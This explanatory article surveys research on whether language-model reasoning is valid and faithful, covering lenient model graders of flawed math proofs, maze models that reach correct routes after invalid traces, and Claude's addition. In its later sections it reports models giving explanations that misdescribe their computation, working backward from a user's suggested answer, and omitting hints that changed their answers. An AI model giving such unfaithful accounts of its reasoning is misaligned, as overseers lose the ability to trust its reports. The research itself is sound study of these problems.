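The comparison somewhat favors people. They graded only solutions to GSM8K problems, while the models also graded solutions to the harder MATH problems and did worse on those. People were also harsher in general, marking down 16.9% of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%. Subtracting the percentage of sound solutions marked down from the percentage of broken ones marked down gives 57.6 points for people, at most 51.6 for GPT-5 and at least 73.9 for Claude Fable 5. The best model therefore distinguished sound from broken solutions better than people did.

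The solving score also measures answer accuracy, because Sun and colleagues marked only the final answers. They call it a measure of producing reasoning, but some of the solutions they counted as correct might be invalid by the standard of the grading test.

### Does a shuffled or shortened solution deserve to fail?

A scrambled solution about a man watching a 52-hour show is not a valid derivation, because its first line uses totals that it hasn't yet worked out. GPT-5.4 called the order "not ideal" but found no logical flaw, on the view that a shuffled solution still contains every statement the argument needs and a reader can put them back in order. The grading instructions also made clear that the solution should fail, since one of their six graded examples was a shuffled solution with a mark of 1.

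Missing steps are harder to judge because every written proof leaves something out. In one problem, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The broken solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles. DeepSeek R1 flagged that the solution never mentions the 15 miles, but gave full marks on the assumption that the student had used the number "internally". The instructions warned against "logical leaps", but none of their examples showed a missing step. People were close to chance on this kind of flaw too.

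Proof graders can also be too strict. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that graders following a marking scheme sometimes treat a long stretch of a proof as unproven because of one trivial omission. Some of the models' failures in VAIR are therefore disagreements about how much detail a solution must include.

This excuse could explain GPT-5's score but not o1's. Shuffled and shortened solutions make up 487 of the 1,001. A grader that accepted all of them and rejected all the others would score 51.3%, almost exactly GPT-5's result. But o1 scored 25.2%, so it must also have accepted at least half of the remaining solutions, which are circular or missing a premise and much harder to defend.

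A model can also notice a flaw without deducting enough marks for it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares how model judges and experts grade real students' work. In two of its published cases, the judge named the student's key error and still gave too high a mark.

### Does the right answer cause the leniency?

Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to an "answer confirmation bias", in which a model that can find the right answer sees it in the solution and then overlooks or excuses flaws in the reasoning. They looked for this bias in the graders' written reasoning and internal computations.

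Claude Haiku 5.5 read each grader's written reasoning and recorded whether the grader first solved the problem itself and what it did about the flaw. Graders often solved the problem first, and many then missed the flaw or noticed something odd and invented a justification for it. These justifications largely disappeared when the solution's answer was wrong. The labels are rough, since Haiku agreed with human annotators on about three quarters of 100 examples and had only a summary of the reasoning for some models. The written reasoning may also be a post hoc rationalization.

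The next experiments use the models' activations instead of relying on the text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it reads. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a weighted sum of these numbers. Sun and colleagues trained probes on four models with public weights to predict whether a solution's reasoning was sound. The training examples were sound solutions that the model had accepted and broken ones that it had rejected.

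The probe for OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B correctly classified about 89% of new examples of these two kinds, but less than half of the broken solutions that the model had accepted. The researchers also trained probes to follow the model through its chain of thought. For the wrongly accepted solutions, the estimated probability that the solution's reasoning was sound began near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict.

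They conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of bad reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict, because the sound solutions in the training examples were exactly the ones the model had accepted. The probe would then always fail on broken solutions that the model accepted, and the rising probability would only show the model settling on its verdict.

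A probe also trained on wrongly accepted solutions doesn't have this problem, and for GPT-oss-20B it still performed near chance on them. Its results varied greatly by type of flaw. It identified 84.0% of the shuffled solutions, while GPT-oss-20B rejected 22.8% of them. The activations therefore contained information about the shuffling that the model's verdict didn't reflect. But the probe may have detected only the unusual order of the text, which the model may not have represented as a flaw.

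Patching tests cause and effect by changing the activations directly:

1. Take a broken solution that the model accepted, and make a copy with the answer raised by one, such as 21 trucks instead of 20.
2. Run the model on the copy and save its activations at the answer.
3. Run the model on the original, replacing its activations at the answer with the saved ones. The text still gives 20, but the model processes it as if it gave 21.

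This changed the verdict from "correct" to "incorrect" in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing the activations in a single layer changed it in 14% to 47% of cases. The rates were similar for all types of flaws, including circular reasoning.

The right answer clearly contributes to the lenient verdicts. But any grader should reject a solution with a wrong answer, so a changed verdict doesn't mean that the model has noticed the bad reasoning. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B accepted a circular solution to an algebra problem before the patch. Afterwards it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, not because the argument was circular. A cleaner test would remove the final answer, so that the grader has no answer to check.

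### Judging one step at a time

The process reward models that Sun and colleagues tested had the same weakness, even though process supervision trains a model to score each step. One of them, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but 67.8% of those with right answers.

Sun and colleagues conjecture that its training may explain why. Human step labels are expensive, so developers often have a language model continue a solution many times from a given step and label the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. A strong model can fill in a missing step or repair a bad one as it continues. The flawed step then gets a good label, so the final answer still influences the training.

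The flaws in VAIR's solutions are artificial, and natural ones may be easier or harder to spot. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. People spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and found 42% of them wrong. They counted a step as wrong if it built on an earlier mistake, even if its own logic was fine.

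Among the 29 judges tested, GPT-5 accepted 94% of the correct steps and caught 79% of the wrong ones, while GPT-4.1 accepted 98% and caught 14%. Weak judges failed by approving nearly everything. More thinking time helped, but a majority vote over several quick judgments made little difference.

Pandit and colleagues also found that the three models checked their own steps more accurately than they wrote them. This seems to contradict VAIR, but a model that marks all its steps correct will be right about every step it wrote correctly, so its checking accuracy will equal its writing accuracy. Scoring higher than that is not a demanding test. The problems were also much harder than VAIR's, so the models had more room to make mistakes when writing.

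*FaithSieve* adds outside evidence to the model's judgment. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use Lean to check parts of a prose proof:

1. A language model splits the proof into small moves. For each, it records what the proof has established and what remains to be shown.
2. It looks for suspicious moves and selects the earliest, along with a few that precede it.
3. It turns each selected move into a claim of the form "given these facts, this follows" and translates the claim into Lean.
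4. A semantic check compares the translation with the original claim. If an assumption has disappeared or the conclusion has changed, the system revises the translation or ignores Lean's result.
5. A prover tries to prove or refute the claim. If it runs out of time, the result counts as inconclusive.

On 350 olympiad-style proofs, GPT-5.4 with this system found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 alone. The system's score fell to 60.9% without the small moves and to 70.9% with a looser check on translations. Both scores are lower than that of GPT-5.4 alone, so a Lean result can make grading worse when it concerns the wrong statement.

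A step that cites the wrong rule can still pass if its conclusion follows from the facts, as it can with the theorem prover that Zheng and colleagues used on logic puzzles.

Research proofs often use concepts that Lean's library lacks. Yifeng Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, kept the proofs in prose and made the judge write out each step in more detail. The judge had to list what each step used from the proof itself and from outside, and give a proof or a precise source for each outside result. It accepted a proof only if every step passed.

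The test used 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof's pilot, 11 of them valid. The strict judge rejected all 10 invalid proofs but also 3 of the valid ones. GPT-5.4, when asked directly, accepted an average of 2.3 invalid proofs and rejected an average of 2.7 valid ones. A simpler method, in which the same base model read one sentence at a time, accepted one invalid proof and rejected two valid ones, making as many mistakes as the strict judge. With so few proofs, the difference could easily be chance. Yifeng Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when asked to find flaws, possibly because it had seen discussions of these public problems in training.

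Two of the wrongful rejections arose because the proofs divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix. Experts in the field take these entries to be positive by convention, but the problem's definition allowed them to be zero.

Making judges stricter often leads them to reject more correct proofs. Sorani and colleagues gave three models a pipeline of summaries and lists of possible issues to use when grading. Wrongful acceptances of prose proofs fell from 7.1% to 4.9% of all verdicts, but the models rejected more correct proofs, and their agreement with experts fell from 66.2% to 63.3%. On the proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, almost always because it was too strict.

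Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the 2025 US olympiad and tested 20 models as graders. Experts also disagreed about marks, but two experts agreed more closely with each other than any model did with the expert marks.

### What a lenient judge does to proof accuracy

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and gets 80 answers right, with sound reasoning behind 40 of them. Its answer accuracy is 80% and its proof accuracy is 40%. A judge reads the 80 solutions with right answers and accepts 36 of the 40 sound ones (90%) and 12 of the 40 unsound ones (30%). The measured proof accuracy is then 48%, so the gap between answer and proof accuracy appears to be 32 points instead of 40. If the judge accepted 75% of the unsound solutions, as o1 did in VAIR, the measured proof accuracy would be 66% and the gap would appear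 to be 14 points.

In general, let θ be the true share of sound solutions among those the judge reads, a the share of sound solutions it accepts, and b the share of unsound ones it accepts. The share it accepts overall is

m = aθ + b(1 − θ)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through the case with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3. This judge overstates the score when fewer than 75% of solutions are sound and understates it when more are. It also makes models look more alike. If 30% of one model's solutions are sound and 70% of another's, the judge accepts 48% and 72%, which shrinks a 40-point difference to 24 points.

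Real judges can distort the score much more. The acceptance rates in Hard2Verify imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct in every step, so the true proof accuracy was 21%. The table shows the accuracy a researcher would have measured with each judge.

| Judge | Sound solutions accepted (of 42) | Flawed solutions accepted (of 158) | Measured proof accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 10 | 23% |
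| o3 | 38 | 38 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 65 | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 126 | 84% |

Even GPT-5's figure is close to the truth partly because its six wrongful rejections offset most of its ten wrongful acceptances.

If a and b are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true share:

θ = (m − b)/(a − b)

In the example with 80 right answers, m is 48/80 = 0.6, which gives θ = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, or 40 sound solutions. Researchers need a sample of solutions graded by people to estimate a and b, and the estimate of b depends on whether the flawed solutions in that sample have right or wrong answers. In VAIR, every model caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. Estimating b for o1 from those solutions would give less than 3% and hardly correct the score, although o1 accepted about 75% of the flawed solutions with right answers.

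*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction also becomes unreliable when a judge is weak, because a − b is then small and dividing by it magnifies every error. For GPT-4.1 on the Hard2Verify solutions, a − b is about 0.18, so a two-point error in the measured score would move the corrected score by about 11 points.

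## Maze solving: correct routes after invalid search traces

A program can check both the route through a maze and every written step of the search for it, so no judge is needed. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University used mazes to test whether written steps must be valid to help a model reach the right answer. They trained some models on mazes with correct searches and others on mazes paired with searches of unrelated mazes. The second group found the right route about as often as the first, and sometimes much more often.

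### From search to training text

A* is a standard method for finding a shortest route. It keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each cell, it adds the distance from the start to the distance left to the goal if there were no walls, and it always explores the open cell with the smallest sum.

In this grid, S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall:

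```
.  .  .
.  .  .
S  #  G
```

With (0,0) as the bottom-left cell, the search produces this trace:

```
create 0 0 c0 c2
close  0 0 c0 c2
create 0 1 c1 c3
close  0 1 c1 c3
create 0 2 c2 c4
create 1 1 c2 c2
close  1 1 c2 c2
create 1 2 c3 c3
create 2 1 c3 c1
close  2 1 c3 c1
create 2 2 c4 c2
create 2 0 c4 c0
close  2 0 c4 c0
```

"Create" puts a cell on the open list and "close" moves it to the closed list. After closing (0,1), A* explores (1,1), which has a sum of 4, instead of (0,2), which has a sum of 6. The search ends when it closes the goal, and the route is up, right, right, down.

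The real mazes had 30 by 30 cells. Each training example contained a maze, a trace in this format and the route. The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights, so they had learned nothing from other text.

A route counts as right if it stays on free cells and ends at the goal, even if it isn't the shortest. To check the trace, a validator replays it with its own two lists and rejects it at the first illegal operation, such as creating a wall cell. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different route from the one the model gives. Stechly and colleagues list no error for exploring cells in the wrong order, so the check is lenient in that respect.

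If the line "create 1 1 c2 c2" were missing from the trace above, the validator would reject the next line because it closes a cell that isn't on the open list, but the route would still be correct.

### Right routes and invalid traces

Stechly and colleagues trained one model on 500,000 loop-free mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm and another on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls. The table shows each model's results on new mazes of the type it was trained on, as percentages of all mazes.

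| Outcome | Wilson mazes | Random walls |
|---|---|---|
| Right route, valid trace | 78.1 | 45.6 |
| Right route, invalid trace | 1.8 | 10.6 |
| Wrong route | 20.1 | 43.8 |

They argue that if correct routes reliably came with valid traces, every correct route would have one. The Wilson model came close to this strict standard, with valid traces for 97.7% of its correct routes.

The reverse mismatch was more common for this model. Across five kinds of maze, 8.2% of its responses contained a legal search that led to a different route from the one it gave. In these cases, the model apparently found a way through the maze but failed to copy it into its answer. Most of the routes it gave in these responses must have been wrong, since nearly all of its correct routes had valid traces.

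Longer searches widened the gap. Stechly and colleagues tested this by training a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens.

| Length of the A* trace | Right route (%) | Right route and valid trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72.8 | 67.9 |
| 1,000–3,500 | 67.8 | 59.6 |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0 | 21.6 |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2 | 8.4 |

On the longest searches, nearly half of the correct routes followed an invalid trace. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the style of A* without its mechanism. But the two columns fall by almost the same amount, 52 and 51 points, from the familiar lengths to the longest. Under the test that FaiRR's builders used, such similar drops suggest that the routes do depend on the traces.

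A trace of 4,000 tokens has roughly 800 operations, and a single incorrect operation makes the whole trace invalid. Some of the rejected traces may therefore have contained most of a useful search. We can't tell from these scores whether the routes came from the traces.

### Traces from the wrong maze

For a more direct test, Stechly and colleagues trained on traces that can't help. They kept the same mazes and routes but paired each maze with the search trace from a different maze. They compared the models on five kinds of maze. Mazes made with Kruskal's algorithm or depth-first search have no loops, like Wilson's. The "drunkard's walk" produces caves with open chambers. The table gives the percentage of correct routes.

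| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

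The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They usually started from the wrong cell or went through walls, as if searching a different maze. Yet the Wilson version found eight times as many correct routes as the model trained without traces. For the random-wall models, the advantage of swapped traces persisted with different starting weights and with a different shuffle.

Swapped traces may have an advantage over correct ones because models trained on them produce malformed text less often. Across the five kinds of maze, 31% of the traces from the random-wall model trained on correct searches contained malformed text, compared with 4% for its swapped counterpart. Writing a correct search of a particular maze is much harder than writing a plausible search that doesn't have to match the maze, and a model whose trace becomes malformed partway through may never produce a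 route.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct routes didn't make the traces valid either. On Wilson mazes, 70 training steps raised the swapped model's accuracy from 83.3% to 93.4%, but it still produced no valid traces. A model trained with three quarters of its traces swapped improved from 60.0% to 91.2% accuracy over 140 steps, while the share of its correct routes with valid traces fell from 30.3% to 13.2%.

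When Stechly and colleagues varied the share of swapped traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than correctness. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* suggests a reason. Its small transformers followed their written steps until the errors in the training steps passed a threshold. Beyond that threshold, altering the written steps barely changed the answer. Similarly, a maze model trained with a few swapped traces may still rely on its trace and be misled by it, while one trained only on swapped traces may learn to find the route without it.

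Stechly and colleagues conclude that intermediate text can raise accuracy without working as a derivation. They say the text can have meaning but doesn't have to, and they recommend checking solutions independently rather than trusting the text. In *Position* (2025), the same group argues that people should stop calling intermediate tokens "thoughts".

### What else could the text be doing?

One possible explanation is that even an invalid trace gives the model more computation before it answers, because a transformer does a fixed amount of work on each token, whatever the token is. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this by replacing the chain of thought with a row of dots.

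In their main task, 3SUM, the model must decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero when only the last digit counts. The real items were rows of digits, but in a single-digit version, the answer for the list 3, 9, 5, 8 is yes because 3 + 9 + 8 = 20. Each dot can handle one pair. At one dot, the network adds 3 and 9 to get 2, and its next layer checks for an 8. The answer then depends only on whether any dot found a match. A model with 34 million parameters solved 3SUM perfectly with the dots but failed to learn it without them.

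The dots helped only under narrow conditions. Pfau and colleagues had to train the model on a mixture of dots and written-out pair sums. Ordinary chains of thought, where later steps depend on earlier ones, didn't teach it to use the dots. In theory, dots help only with work that can run in parallel, because a dot is the same whatever the model has computed and so can't carry a result into the next step as written text can. Pfau and colleagues say that dots shouldn't make graph connectivity solvable, which is the problem of whether a path joins two points in a network. Solving a maze is a problem of this kind, although the theory concerns networks of unlimited size and doesn't rule out that dots could help on 30-by-30 grids.

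Language models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from filler, but later ones do. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on competition problems it had to answer immediately. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% on a two-step question about letters. The filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, as the computation account predicts, because a model can't work on a question it hasn't read.

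That can't be the full explanation, because *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) found improvements from filler placed before the question, including 55 repetitions of "he". The paper attributes the improvements to the filler shifting the model's internal activations in a helpful direction.

A second account is that the tokens store intermediate results in a form that needn't make sense as English. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes them as carrying the state of a computation from one token to the next. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) removed everything except numbers and symbols and concluded that the intermediate results matter more than complete sentences. On five-digit multiplication, a model did even better when a single special token replaced each number.

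This account fits ordinary chains of thought better than swapped traces. Training paired each maze with an unrelated trace, so it did not encourage the models to put information about the maze into the text. If the models did any useful computation while writing the trace, it probably happened in their activations, as with the dots.

Kambhampati offers a looser hypothesis in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He compares the text to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words hardly matter as long as they make the right answer easier to retrieve. Stechly and colleagues call a version of this idea speculative.

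The benefit could also come from training. Predicting thousands of search steps may teach a model which cells are next to each other, which would help it find routes even if the trace did nothing at test time. Making a swapped model answer without its trace would roughly test this.

None of these accounts implies that the amount of text measures a problem's difficulty. Stechly and colleagues cite a companion paper, *Performative Thinking?* (2025), which tested a model trained on Wilson mazes on 100 grids with no maze. The model solved five and often kept writing until it reached the length limit.

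### Where valid traces do help

The main experiments used small models trained only on mazes. Stechly and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the searches written in English. On new Wilson mazes, it got at least 98% of routes right whether the training traces were correct, swapped or absent. On depth-first mazes, it got 99.3% right after training with correct traces, 78.2% with none and 76.6% with swapped ones. On the drunkard's-walk caves, training without traces gave the best result, 61.5%, compared with 53.4% for correct traces and 38.1% for swapped ones.

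Stechly and colleagues consider this largely consistent with their main results, and note that training on swapped traces brought large gains over the untrained model, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But training on routes alone brought these gains too. Results with swapped traces were mostly slightly worse than with routes alone, and much worse in the caves.

In the most informative follow-up, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, including Kambhampati, trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on artificial school word problems with up to 15 operations. The table gives answer accuracy in per cent. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

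| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

On this task, swapped traces were worse than no traces, and valid traces made a very large difference on hard problems. So the maze result doesn't hold for every task, even among small models trained from scratch.

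The second row shows that a trace can fail the validity check and still be useful. Scrambling the start made every trace invalid, but the scrambled part still contained the names and numbers, and the rest was a readable derivation. An all-or-nothing check gives such a trace the same result as one copied from another problem.

Training only on valid traces didn't guarantee that the model would produce valid ones either. Of the right answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no format or arithmetic errors, and nearly all of these used the wrong quantity in some step.

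In one problem from the paper, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). To count a manatee's organs, a model should add its glands and ilea. If the model instead adds the number of manatees to the number of ilea, it still gets 39, but the step is meaningless.

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) found that models gave right answers with wrong traces for part of training, and that enough further training closed the gap. When Puduppully and colleagues doubled the number of training steps, the gap on longer problems remained. The results may differ because this gap appears on problems longer than any in training.

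Puduppully and colleagues are more cautious than the maze paper. They write that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that they didn't measure whether the traces were faithful. (The next case, on mental addition in Claude, takes up tests that alter a model's chain of thought.)

*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that language models already trained on ordinary text can improve more from flawed solutions written by a model than from correct human ones, apparently because the flawed solutions are closer to what they would write themselves. This can't explain the maze results, because those models started from random weights and had no earlier training for the traces to resemble.

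The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine agreed that failures of smaller models may not carry over to the strongest current systems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that its model reasons "like a human would" and that anyone could read the released chain of thought behind its proof on the unit distance problem, but OpenAI released a rewritten summary. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought, so outsiders can't check them as they can a maze trace.

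## Mental addition in Claude: a valid explanation of a different computation

A valid derivation can misdescribe how the model got its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a simple example from Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked for 36 + 59 in one word, and Claude answered "95". When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

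Each of those steps is correct, so Claude would get full marks for both the answer and the proof. But when the researchers traced how the model had produced "95", they found a different method that involved no carrying.

### A rough total and a last digit

Claude worked on the sum along parallel paths:

- One path estimated the size. It treated the numbers as roughly 36 and roughly 60 and arrived at a total near 92.
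- Another path found the last digit. One number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the total ends in 5.

The two paths together determine the answer. If the first narrows the total to between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the total must be 95. This works for any ten consecutive numbers, since each last digit appears among them exactly once. The tens digit comes from the estimate, so there is nothing to carry.

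Claude's explanation was therefore partly right, because Claude had memorised that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. Only the carrying was false. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to add and to explain addition by separate processes. Its training text is full of explanations of the school method, so it learned to write similar ones. Its own way of adding developed because it produced right answers, whether or not it matched those explanations.

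Other models also add using methods that aren't taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by rotating along it, which they compare to moving the hand of a clock. On a ten-hour clock, for example, nine hours after 6 is 5.

### How an attribution graph shows this

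Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons using "features" that are easier to interpret. The version for Claude has 30 million features, but only a few hundred are active at any one word. For addition, the researchers could check exactly what a feature responds to by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One feature responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9.

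An attribution graph shows how the features produced one particular word of output. Building and testing one takes four steps:

1. Swap the neurons for features, and fix the model's attention as it was on this prompt. Add an error term for whatever the features miss, so that the output matches the original exactly.
2. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, the contributions simply add up.
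3. Remove the features and links that matter least, and group similar features by hand.
4. Go back to the original model, suppress a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Claude answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 9", Claude answered 91, though by the same logic the answer should have ended in 2, the last digit of 6 + 6.

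The "6 and 9" feature also works outside plain sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Claude predict the year, 1995, which is 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the network needs such in-between features at all. Before its activation threshold, a feature's response f is a weighted sum of its inputs, which implies that

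f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If a feature detected totals of 5 directly from the two digits, both terms on the left would be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to a total of 4 or 6. The network therefore can't compute the total from the digits in one step.

### What the graph can miss

The method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they published their successes. The features also reproduce the neurons imperfectly, and even a perfect copy of the output could come from a different mechanism. The suppression experiments address this, but only coarsely, because they act on whole groups of features and the graph's predictions become much less reliable many layers after the change.

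Holding the attention fixed hides another part of the computation. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the option's letter but didn't show how Claude knew that 1945 was right.

So a graph without a carry can't prove that Claude did no carrying anywhere. Still, the paths in the graph are enough to produce 95, and suppressing them mostly had the predicted effects, which is much stronger evidence than Claude's own account of how it added.

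A more important qualification is that Claude had no room to write any working before it answered, and gave its explanation afterwards. If it had written out the carrying first, it might well have used that working to reach the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined chains of thought. In one problem, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 and use the result, and the graph showed that it really did work from the square root of 64. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. Claude can't calculate that cosine directly. The prompt included an answer of 4 that the user had worked out by hand, and the graph showed Claude dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it presented as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new one.

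The true cosine is about 0.755, so a grader who allowed rounding to one decimal place would pass the step. Only the graph and the changed suggestions reveal the problem.

### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Most tests of faithfulness leave the inside of the model alone and alter the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the researchers took chains of thought by a 175-billion-parameter model and changed them in two main ways:

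- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. Introducing a mistake into the text by changing 24% to 20% led the model to calculate 6%, which wasn't among the options, and choose 4.67% instead.

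The table gives the results for five of the eight question sets. The last two columns show how often the answer changed, from 0 (never, wherever the researchers intervened) to 1 (always).

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
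| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model almost always gave the same answer to school science questions whatever happened to its reasoning, but its answers to the algebra questions in AQuA often depended on that reasoning. How much the answers depended on reasoning didn't match how much reasoning improved the score. On LogiQA, reasoning hardly improved the score, yet the answers depended on it more than on any other set except AQuA.

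Lanham and colleagues note that they couldn't check their test results against the model's internal reasoning because they had no independent view of it. When a mistake is added to the model's written reasoning and the answer doesn't change, the result is especially hard to interpret now that models are better at noticing mistakes.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models. They gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school word problem, either correct or with an arithmetic error, and asked them to finish it. The table shows the percentage of right answers for six of the models across 100 problems.

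| Model | Correct beginning | Beginning with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

In one problem, the altered text had 42 + 14 = 54 buttons. GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the text had 40 − 7 = 89, and Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, corrected it to 33 and got the right total. Gemini had read the text carefully, but a score that counts only changed answers would not distinguish it from a model that ignored the text.

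Mistral Large is a harder case. Given the same faulty subtraction, it announced a careful review and recalculated everything, but never identified the error.

Other corruptions caused smaller losses, averaging 18 points for arithmetic errors, about 9 for changed units, and 3 or less for skipped steps, irrelevant additions and false statements attributed to the problem's author. Aravindan and Kejriwal were measuring robustness, and the models hadn't written the solutions, so a model's response to them is only indirect evidence of how it uses its own reasoning.

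Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared editing the text of a model's reasoning with a more direct test. Much as the VAIR researchers did with graders, they changed the model's activations while it worked from its own reasoning, and they predicted in advance which new answer should result. Text editing suggested that the reasoning drove the answer 88.2% of the time, 11.4 points more than the activation test on the same items. The difference reached 20 points on the easiest items. This is possibly because an edited sentence gives the model new information, which it may follow even if the original sentence played no part in the answer.

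Agreement between text and activations isn't enough either. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that are active both when a model reasons in writing and when it answers directly. They conclude that this overlap can't reliably show faithfulness, and that a tester has to remove the shared concepts and see whether the answer becomes less likely.

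### Planting a hint

Another kind of test adds something to the question. In a widely used version introduced in 2025, Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If the hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

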